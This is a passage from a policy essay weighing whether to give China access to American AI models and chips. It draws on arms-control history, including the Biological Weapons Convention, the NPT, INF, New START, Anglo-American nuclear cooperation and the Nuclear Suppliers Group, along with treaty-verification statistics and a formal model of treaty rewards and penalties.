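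China could benefit from this project without taking part. Linux runs on servers worldwide, including in China, so a repair to it protects Chinese users as well. China would not get the full benefit, because the partners could see weaknesses first and would presumably pay most attention to the software they use themselves. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the weakness was, and they can exploit it on any computer whose owner has not installed the update.

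Two months later, the United States temporarily suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Nationality is a crude guide to risk. A rule based on it can shut out a Chinese intelligence officer, but it can also shut out a trusted engineer from an allied country, and an American citizen could still pass answers to Beijing. Users also keep whatever they learned before a suspension.

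In an oversight regime, China would be more likely to ask for permission to test American models than for unrestricted use of them. Testing a model takes far fewer requests than copying it. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, for example, drew on 30 malicious cybersecurity requests and 30 public jailbreaks. Trying every combination ten times would take 9,000 requests. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using more than 16 million exchanges to copy its models, nearly 1,800 times as many. A limit on the number of requests could therefore allow useful testing and still make copying difficult.

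Some tests would still be risky under such a limit. Long tests, in which a model works for hours on a simulated attack, produce much more material per request, and even a single answer might contain a working attack on a real system. Chinese testers could start with the simulated networks and invented targets that British and American testers already use, and leave out tests that involve developing new weapons or finding weaknesses in real software.

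### What China may already be taking

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect the 16 million exchanges. The US security agencies' later figure of billions of tokens is roughly consistent with this, because 16 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would total 16 billion tokens. But the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records, so their figure may not be independent confirmation.

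Chinese officials have rejected such accusations as groundless. In 2025, DeepSeek also denied that its R1 model had learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages used in training could have contained text written by other companies' AI. The denial covers only that earlier model, so it doesn't answer the 2026 accusations. DeepSeek has as strong an interest in denying that it copied as Anthropic has in alleging it.

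The evidence for these claims varies in quality. The Linwei Ding case is the best documented, because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury and the defence could challenge them. It shows that one employee stole secrets, but it does not show that Beijing ordered him to. Anthropic runs the servers, so it is well placed to know that somebody made millions of suspicious requests, but outsiders would need the account records to judge whether it has identified the right companies. It is even less certain how much the copied answers improved Chinese models, because Chinese researchers have also made their own advances.

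Using false accounts to copy a model's answers breaks the company's terms of service but, unlike stealing the model's parameters, yields only what the model wrote. Developers also distil their own large models, training smaller, cheaper ones on the large models' answers, so a Chinese company's use of distillation is not evidence that it used an American model.

If the accusations are true, they suggest that Chinese companies would exploit any access they received, but they also show that exclusion has not stopped these companies from getting the models' answers, since Anthropic did not sell its services in China at the time. An official testing programme would give them few additional answers, and American companies would at least know who was asking and could stop answering. Unlimited commercial access would be much harder to defend, because it would make copying cheaper and more reliable.

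### Technology as a reward: the nuclear evidence

Governments have long offered useful technology to states that accept limits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. That technology could also help them build the weapons they promised not to acquire, because reactors produce plutonium and engineers gain nuclear expertise by running them.

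Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, tested whether this danger is real in *Atomic Assistance* (2012). He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation and compared countries that had signed many with those that had signed few or none. Countries with more agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after he controlled for other differences between them. He argues that help with civil technology makes a weapons programme cheaper, which tempts leaders to start one if they later face a threat.

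*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found a similar pattern in international aid to that in deals between two governments. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose technical help is the most widely available kind, were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium, which can also provide material for a bomb. The agency gives other kinds of help too, such as with medical uses of radiation, so its programme as a whole is less worrying than this finding suggests.

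*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) presents the strongest numerical challenge. Miller counted how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000, with each country in each year as one observation.

| Nuclear energy in that year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
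| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |

In the first two rows, countries with energy programmes are more likely to start seeking weapons. If these yearly chances held for 30 years, about 14 per cent of countries with a programme would do so, compared with 6 per cent of the others. But the 0.51 per cent comes from about four weapons programmes and the 0.17 per cent from only one, so a single disputed case can change the result considerably. Iran is such a case, because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began.

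Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which accounted for other differences between countries. He found no statistically significant link between nuclear energy and seeking weapons in any of them, and in seven the estimated chance was lower for countries with nuclear energy. In the model least favourable to his argument that still accounted for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, while an industrial base raised them about sevenfold. Once countries had started weapons programmes, nuclear energy made little difference to their success. Four of the nine with an energy programme got the bomb, as did three of the eight without one.

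These results don't refute Fuhrmann, because Miller counted power reactors that countries had built or begun, while Fuhrmann counted agreements. More than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting a reactor. Help with nuclear skills could increase the risk even if running a power station does not. But a government that secretly wants a bomb also has a reason to sign such agreements, and statistical models can only partly separate the effects of its existing ambitions from the effects of the help.

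Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons. One possible reason is that scientists with foreign contacts find it easier to leave. AI cooperation could have the same effect, since a Chinese researcher who joins an international project may later take a job abroad. The usual list of China's gains leaves out this potential loss.

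Miller's explanation for his results is more useful for designing a reward. He argues that a nuclear energy program makes a country easier to watch, because the program draws attention from foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies. In 1983, the CIA thought an Iraqi bomb would depend on a foreign reactor, but Iraq went on to develop enrichment technology largely unnoticed. An energy program also makes a country dependent on imports. When Miller wrote, only 12 countries made the fuel rods that most reactors need, and all but one belonged to a group that sets conditions on nuclear exports.

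### Would chips work like reactors?

China's nuclear industry is a reason not to count on a state staying dependent on foreign technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that the industry grew in large part by systematically acquiring such technology. Yanliang Pan, who has written a short history of US-China nuclear diplomacy for the American Foreign Service Association, thinks the engagement benefited both countries. The plant at Haiyang, in Shandong province, gives some support to both views. Westinghouse gained business from the American-designed reactors operating there, but by 2024 China was building more units to its own version of the design, which reduced its need for Westinghouse.

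AI chips may be harder to copy than reactors, since China still can't match the best chipmaking machines and factories. But China would have good reason to use American chips only until it could make its own. The nuclear studies also mostly test whether help leads a state without a bomb to get one. China already has advanced AI, so the question is how much American chips would speed up its progress.

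A licensed chip would be worth less to China than it first appears if it replaced one that China was going to get anyway. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling has a wide range, but its central figure implies that China's total computing power equals about 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington rewarded China with licences for another 200,000 and Chinese buyers then smuggled 50,000 fewer. China's computing power would grow by 7.5 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent it would have grown if nothing else had changed.

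Licensed chips, unlike smuggled ones, could also come with conditions. Washington could require China to install them in declared data centres and let inspectors count them. This would copy the part of the nuclear bargain that makes civil programmes easier to monitor. But China could move its secret work to Chinese or smuggled chips and use the American ones for everything else, so inspectors would still need to search for undeclared sites.

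The dependence Miller describes would be harder to reproduce by selling chips. A reactor needs new fuel regularly, but a chip keeps working for years after the buyer breaks a promise. Renting out chips is closer to supplying fuel, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. It can also see how much computing power the customer uses. China probably wouldn't put military work on computers that an American company could watch or switch off, but its hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses might use them.

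## What happened when distrusted states were admitted to arms control?

Arms-control treaties are better evidence than chip sales of how a distrusted government behaves once it has accepted limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), some Americans believe these treaties do little to restrain adversaries and too much to restrain the United States, while many others believe they limit forces and protect against surprise. There is some support for both views in the history.

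The table compares six cases by what the state promised, what outsiders could check, what the state did, and how others found out.

| Case | Promise | What outsiders could check | What the state did | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | Nothing on site | Ran a large secret programme | Defectors |
| Iraq, Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear weapons | Declared nuclear material | Enriched uranium in secret | Inspections after the 1991 war |
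| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear weapons | Declared sites, from 1992 | Hid plutonium, left and tested a bomb | Chemical samples and satellite images |
| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons | Declared stockpile; sites of attacks | Gave up its declared stockpile but continued attacks | Samples and witnesses |
| Soviet Union and Russia, INF Treaty | No medium-range ground-launched missiles | Bases, destruction and a factory, until 2001 | Destroyed 1,846 missiles; later tested a banned one, according to Washington | US intelligence |
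| Russia, New START | Caps on long-range nuclear forces | 18 inspections a year, until 2020 | Stayed near the caps but ended inspections | It refused openly |

### A promise nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

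The Soviet government cheated from the beginning. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. The programme produced huge quantities of anthrax, smallpox virus and other agents, and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments got a strong hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign government had the right to inspect the site. Western officials learned how large the programme was only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

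The programme had 50,000 employees, yet it ran for 16 years before Pasechnik left. If it was that large throughout, its staff worked about 800,000 person-years in that time. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 people would produce one defector every 800 years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel and many employees may not have known what their work was for, whereas AI engineers often change jobs and countries. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on insiders alone to expose secret projects.

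### Inspectors in the wrong buildings

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969 and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the nuclear material it declared. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. But during the 1980s, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The agency could in theory have asked to see places Iraq had not declared, but its inspectors went where Iraq expected them.

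Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, they photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. It was in force in 142 states by the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). American negotiators raised a similar problem in 2001, when they rejected proposed inspections for biological weapons. Ambassador Mahley worried about companies' secrets and also objected that a cheater could still hide major work in "legitimately undeclared facilities", as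 Wasil and colleagues record.

Wider access also allowed inspectors to clear Iraq. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own search teams later confirmed the inspectors' finding. A Chinese official could conclude from this, as from the Iran deal, that passing inspections doesn't protect a state from a rival that has decided not to believe the results.

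North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't admit inspectors until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium, a bomb material, only once and in a tiny amount. Within months, chemical traces showed that it had done so more than once. When the IAEA asked in 1993 to see two suspected waste sites photographed by American satellites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It put off leaving and in 1994 accepted a freeze on its plutonium work in exchange for energy aid. It left in 2003 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

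Inspectors caught North Korea quickly, but other governments couldn't make the penalty large enough to deter it. In the earlier deterrence formula, the chance of detection (p) was high, but North Korea judged that the bomb (G) was worth more than what it would lose (C). Outsiders now know less about its nuclear work. The IAEA inferred from a two-month shutdown in 2024 that North Korea could have refuelled its main reactor, and outsiders saw inside one enrichment plant because state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit.

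### Removing weapons from a cheater

Syria already had a bad record when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. It had never told the IAEA about a reactor it was building at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007. It joined the convention under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people.

The Syrian government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 foreign ships had carried them away for destruction. But its forces continued to use chemical weapons, including sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collected evidence from victims, soil and munition fragments.

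The convention has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which any member can request and the accused state can't refuse, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. OPCW members didn't suspend Syria's rights until April 2021, more than seven years after it joined, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. After President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

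Syria didn't comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention after it was admitted, but joining led to the removal of most of a chemical weapons stockpile that Assad could have used or armed groups could have captured. An AI agreement could partly succeed in the same way if a state handed over some of its chips and hid the rest. The gain would be smaller if the hidden chips were enough for the training that other governments feared most.

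### Watching missiles disappear

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, after the United States had deployed new missiles in Europe. Both promised to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and lived beside one of its missile factories.

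The factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one stage of it looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore measured what left the gate and could X-ray a container to see which missile was inside. They could tell the two missiles apart because their dimensions differed. AI inspectors would face a similar problem, but they couldn't rely on the dimensions of AI chips to solve it.

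Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American officials said Russia had tried to disguise what the missile could do by testing it first over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then over short distances from a mobile one. Russia answered that the missile couldn't fly 500 kilometres and displayed its launch container in 2019, but nobody can tell a missile's range from its container. The United States left the treaty that August.

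The violation that the United States alleges came after the inspections ended, but continued inspections might not have prevented it, because American inspectors had been watching the gate in Votkinsk and the missile's designer is based in Yekaterinburg.

### New START, with and without inspectors

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

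By 2020, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about their forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Each country was allowed 18 inspections a year, which comes to 324 for both over nine years, and they made four more in early 2020, so both appear to have used their full allowance every year.

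The inspections were good at detecting large violations. Inspectors could count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and 30 checks over three years would have had a 96 per cent chance. If Russia had done this to only one missile in fifty, the chance in a single year would have been 18 per cent.

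The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, citing Western travel restrictions, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. In January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of violating the treaty (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023). The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to The Republic. The United States then withheld its own data and revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

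After inspections stopped, American officials could still tell roughly what Russia was doing. They had "high confidence" that Russia made no large-scale move above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number for part of the year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Launchers are much easier to count by satellite than the warheads inside a missile. The officials concluded that Russia's breaches did not threaten American national security, which suggests that the cap continued to restrain Russia for some time without inspections.

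New START expired on 5 February 2026, so neither the United States nor Russia can now demand an inspection. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea", but the United States never replied formally. A week after the expiry, Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, Fox News). *The Aftermath*, a Federation of American Scientists report, estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry, though it describes this as highly unlikely.

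In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits. Daryl Kimball, who directs the association, calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

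### What China has promised and refused

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, then signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. Because China joined the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, the treaty did not limit its arsenal and only barred it from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention was more demanding, requiring China to declare its former weapons facilities and open its chemical industry to international inspectors.

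China's record includes several disputes. In 1995, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The United States decided against sanctions after China promised in May 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards. China's missile exports have caused similar disputes, but these don't show how China behaves as a member, because the group that restricts such exports has never admitted it.

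The U.S. Department of State assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would include its first years in the Biological Weapons Convention. China has reported to the other members every year since 1989, but has never disclosed such a programme or the two places, Beijing and Lingbao, where American officials think it made the weapons. They also worry about Chinese military research on toxins.

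The department calls these "concerns", a category for cases where the facts or the law remain uncertain. It uses the stronger word "violation" for North Korea, Iran and Syria. The United States is judging its rivals here, and finds itself in full compliance in the same document, so it would have little reason to understate China's offences in public, though classified annexes may contain more.

In the most serious recent accusation, American officials said in February 2026 that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, setting off the explosion in a large cavern to muffle the shock. They cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China called the charge unfounded and a pretext for new American tests.

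*US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion. But its network reliably detects only explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and American officials say China prepared for tests in the hundreds of tonnes. Its statement therefore doesn't settle whether China tested. An on-site inspection might have, but the test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. American officials also say China refused to allow seismic stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own.

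China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear forces. It says the United States and Russia should cut theirs first, since it has an estimated 600 warheads and they have about 4,000 each, according to Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026). This argument has weakened as China's arsenal has grown from roughly 200 warheads. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the American projection of just over 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, unless he meant only some kinds of weapon.

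Xi's statement in Shenzhen left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts. This is weak evidence of a change, because Trump said the same morning that China would stop building only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That cut would still leave the United States with about three times as many warheads as China has now.

China also links arms control to other disputes. American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

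### Did joining change China?

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Social States* (2008) that taking part in international institutions changed Chinese policy between 1980 and 2000. He describes three ways this can happen. Officials may copy how others work to function in an unfamiliar forum. A government may accept a rule because it wants other states' approval or fears their disapproval. Long contact with foreign colleagues may persuade officials that a different policy is right.

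Johnston finds copying in China's work at the UN disarmament conference in Geneva, which required China to train specialists and set up new offices. His best example of concern for reputation is the test-ban treaty, which China signed in 1996. China had conducted about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave China with far less test data. Johnston argues that threats and rewards don't explain the decision well, and that Chinese leaders didn't want other countries to blame them for blocking a popular treaty.

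McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms-control commitments "poor" but lists no cases. He does cite Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's years of arms-control talks in Geneva seem not to have persuaded them, but they are only one group within the government.

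Johnston and McGuire partly answer different questions. Johnston explains why China accepted commitments, and McGuire judges whether it kept them. The alleged 2020 test matters to both because it concerns Johnston's best example. If China did test in secret, its concern for reputation led it to sign the treaty and then to hide its violation. If it didn't, it has respected a burdensome ban for three decades without being legally obliged to, which would be strong evidence against McGuire's judgment.

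On the public evidence, "secretive" is a fairer description of China's record than "poor". Most of the disputes remain unresolved because China hasn't let outsiders check. Johnston's evidence ends in 2000, before Xi came to power and China's nuclear expansion. It supports including Chinese scientists and officials in AI talks, where they could develop expertise and contacts, but it gives little reason to expect the talks would lead Beijing to accept limits on its most valuable technology.

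### Does membership restrain states, or do restrained states join?

More than 190 countries have joined the NPT, and none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* North Korea fits this claim only because it left before it tested a bomb. The claim also doesn't prove that the treaty works, because states that never wanted nuclear weapons were the most willing to join.

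Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 states have little interest in the bomb and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying to build one, while ten others each have a 30 per cent chance. If the 90 join a treaty and the ten stay out, members will be 30 times less likely than non-members to seek the bomb, even if the treaty has no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu try to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimate how willing each state was to accept international commitments in general, based on which treaties it had joined or refused. They then compare NPT members with non-members, taking that willingness into account. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons, so Fuhrmann and Lupu conclude that the treaty helped limit the spread of these weapons.

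This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government could readily sign treaties on trade and human rights and still want a bomb, in which case its general willingness to sign would be a poor guide to its nuclear plans. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies with varied results, and whether the treaty's effect can be measured at all. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, and the few that never did include India, Pakistan and Israel, which all built the bomb.

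The finding also covers states that promised not to acquire a weapon, whereas an AI agreement between China and the United States would be more like New START, in which two armed rivals limited the weapons they already had.

### Counting missiles and judging models

The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that an AI agreement should give inspectors access to undeclared sites from the start. If inspectors could visit only the data centres on China's list, they might repeat the IAEA's experience at Tuwaitha. Governments would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to a violation. The OPCW's members took more than seven years to suspend Syria, and a state eight months behind in AI could catch up long before such a decision.

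New START is the most useful model for a limit on chips. Under the treaty, US inspectors counted covered warheads without seeing how Russia built them. Inspectors could similarly count the chips in a data centre without learning what the chips compute. Random visits would also detect large violations more reliably than small ones.

But New START could tolerate small violations. Thirty extra warheads would have put Russia about 2 per cent over its cap and hardly changed the balance between the two countries. With AI, a single secret training run might produce a model better than any the other country had. Inspectors would then need a high chance of finding one hidden site, and a good estimate of the total would not be enough.

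A limit on what models can do would be even harder to verify. Rivals can disagree about the abilities of a single missile, as they did over the 9M729 even after Russia displayed its container. A missile's range stays roughly the same unless engineers modify it, but a model can become more capable after an inspection because someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools. Its owner may also know about abilities that the inspectors missed.

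AI disarmament would also be harder to verify. INF inspectors watched workers crush or burn missiles, which made them unusable. If a Chinese or American company deleted a forbidden model in front of inspectors, the inspectors would have no way to confirm that the company hadn't kept a copy.

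## What happened when capable states were kept out?

Governments have also refused distrusted states technology, membership or even contact. Critics often say such refusals backfire because the excluded state builds what it needs itself and then has no obligations to the states that excluded it. To test this claim, it helps to know whether the state would have built the technology even if it had not been refused, and how much longer it took without help.

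The effect of exclusion also depends on what other states withheld. A state that can't buy technology may lack reactor fuel or machine tools, while one that is only denied a seat in a regime lacks a vote and the information members share, but its engineers can continue their work.

### Britain after 1946

The United States once shut out an ally that had helped it build the atomic bomb. The two countries merged their nuclear projects in 1943, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Britain expected to go on sharing the results after the war. But the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred officials from giving bomb material to any foreign government. It also stopped exchanges on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, which Congress never did. British scientists still in the United States lost access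 to papers they had written days earlier. Britain did keep its seat on the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw nuclear relations between the two countries.

Britain would very probably have wanted a bomb without the Act. It formally decided to build one on 8 January 1947, a week after the Act took effect, but ministers had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, only a month after President Truman promised full cooperation. Brown (2008), in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, gives three British motives: fear of the Soviet Union, distrust of the United States and a wish to remain a great power. The Act can only have strengthened the distrust.

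The Act did affect how Britain got the bomb. The United States would not supply helium to cool the plutonium reactors, so British engineers used air. They also had to build a new uranium plant, which cost £5.5 million. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, just over six years after Truman signed the Act, and had only 14 bombs in 1956.

After the first Soviet test in 1949, Britain offered to stop making bombs if the United States fully exchanged nuclear information with it and stored American bombs in Britain under British control. The deal would have given Britain weapons well before 1952. Several American officials and senators opposed it, and it collapsed after police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy in the British programme, in February 1950. His spying showed that American fears about British security were justified, but refusing the offer meant that Britain kept a second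 Western bomb industry going that it had been willing to close.

The United States also needed Britain's share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, since American demand was rising while Britain's stockpile grew. In January 1948, it agreed to share some technical information with Britain and in return got all the Congo's ore for 1948 and 1949. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) loosened the rules a little further by allowing some secret data to go abroad if the President approved.

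Winston Churchill hoped that Britain's 1952 atomic test would restore full cooperation with the United States, but the Americans tested a hydrogen device a month later. One congressman said of an exchange with Britain, "We would be trading a horse for a rabbit". British ministers decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too, and their scientists tested one successfully in November 1957.

President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law in October 1957, weeks before Britain's successful test, so the test alone does not explain why Britain was let back in. Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, shows that he made the promise weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to the historian Baylis, Eisenhower already thought the 1946 Act was a mistake, and American scientists and officials worked with British ones to get rid of it. Britain's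 progress probably helped more with Congress, whose amended law allowed the closest cooperation only with countries that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The law therefore rewarded an ally for developing these weapons, which the 1946 Act was supposed to prevent. Eisenhower cited Britain's progress when he approved the new agreement.

Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defense Agreement on 3 July 1958. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes the two countries' programmes before then as separate and parallel. Afterwards, Britain did less alone, cancelling its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and agreeing to buy American Polaris missiles in 1962. When it later bought Trident missiles, the United States expected defence commitments in return. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had wanted to "stay in the nuclear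 club", according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents. He succeeded, but the United States gained more influence over Britain's nuclear forces by helping than it had by refusing. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that the two governments have removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment.

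### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India chose to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India could join only by promising never to acquire nuclear weapons. It refused, and in May 1974 it tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water, so foreign help contributed more to India's first test than exclusion did.

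Canada stopped helping India, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) records that the group then went thirteen years without meeting or changing its list of controlled goods. President Carter also exempted India from sanctions. The suppliers tightened their rules only in 1992, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme.

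Even these leaky controls slowed India's civilian programme. India began building two Canadian-designed reactors in Rajasthan less than three years apart, but the second started commercial operation in 1981, more than seven years after the first. India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000. By 2008, a shortage of uranium had forced many of its reactors to run at about half capacity. The shortage was partly due to poor planning of uranium mining, but imports would have covered it.

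The controls did much less to stop the weapons. India tested five more devices in 1998. A country with a little uranium can arm itself long before it can power its cities, because a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, while a power station needs tonnes of fuel every year.

In September 2008, 34 years after India's first nuclear test, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules at Washington's request. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned reactors under international inspection, tighten its export controls and continue a voluntary halt to testing. It could use the other eight reactors however it chose. The deal set no limit on India's arsenal, and imported fuel could free Indian uranium for bombs. India gained access to the group's technology but still isn't a member.

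### When a regime gains by leaving a state out

Verdier's model explains why a regime might choose not to offer a state like India enough to join. The founders, the first nuclear powers, act as a single buyer seeking each other state's agreement to give up the right to nuclear weapons. Those other states come in rival pairs, such as Brazil and Argentina.

Let z be the advantage a state gains if it has the bomb and its rival doesn't, before subtracting the cost c of building it. If only the rival has the bomb, the state loses z. If both build it, neither gains an advantage and each loses c. The founders offer a reward a for joining and threaten a penalty d for staying out. If the rival builds the bomb, a state that joins and disarms gets a − z, while a state that refuses and arms gets −c − d, so it joins if a is at least z − c − d. The condition is the same if the rival disarms. If z is 10,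 c is 4 and d is 2, the reward must be at least 4.

The founders also have to stop members from cheating. If q is the chance that cheating goes unnoticed, and the founders offer the smallest reward that works, the penalty for cheating must be at least (z − c)q/(1 − q) + d. Including these states therefore requires a larger penalty when verification is weaker. In the example, the minimum penalty is 8 when inspectors miss half of all violations and 26 when they miss 80 per cent.

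If the founders punish outsiders more, they must also punish cheaters more. Raising d, the punishment for outsiders, from 2 to 4 lets them cut the reward from 4 to 2. But states then join partly out of fear, so the penalty for cheating has to rise from 8 to 10.

The choice between a treaty, a private deal and exclusion depends on how much each state wants for joining. Suppose five states would need rewards of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each negotiation costs the founders 5. A single treaty has to offer every state 10, so it costs 55. Five private deals cost 30 in rewards and 25 in negotiations, also 55 in total. The founders do better with a treaty that pays 6 to each of the three easiest states and private deals with the other two, for a total of 51. But if each state's disarmament is worth only 14 to the founders, they should leave out the fifth state, because a deal with it would cost 15.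 They may still punish it to discourage others from holding out for more.

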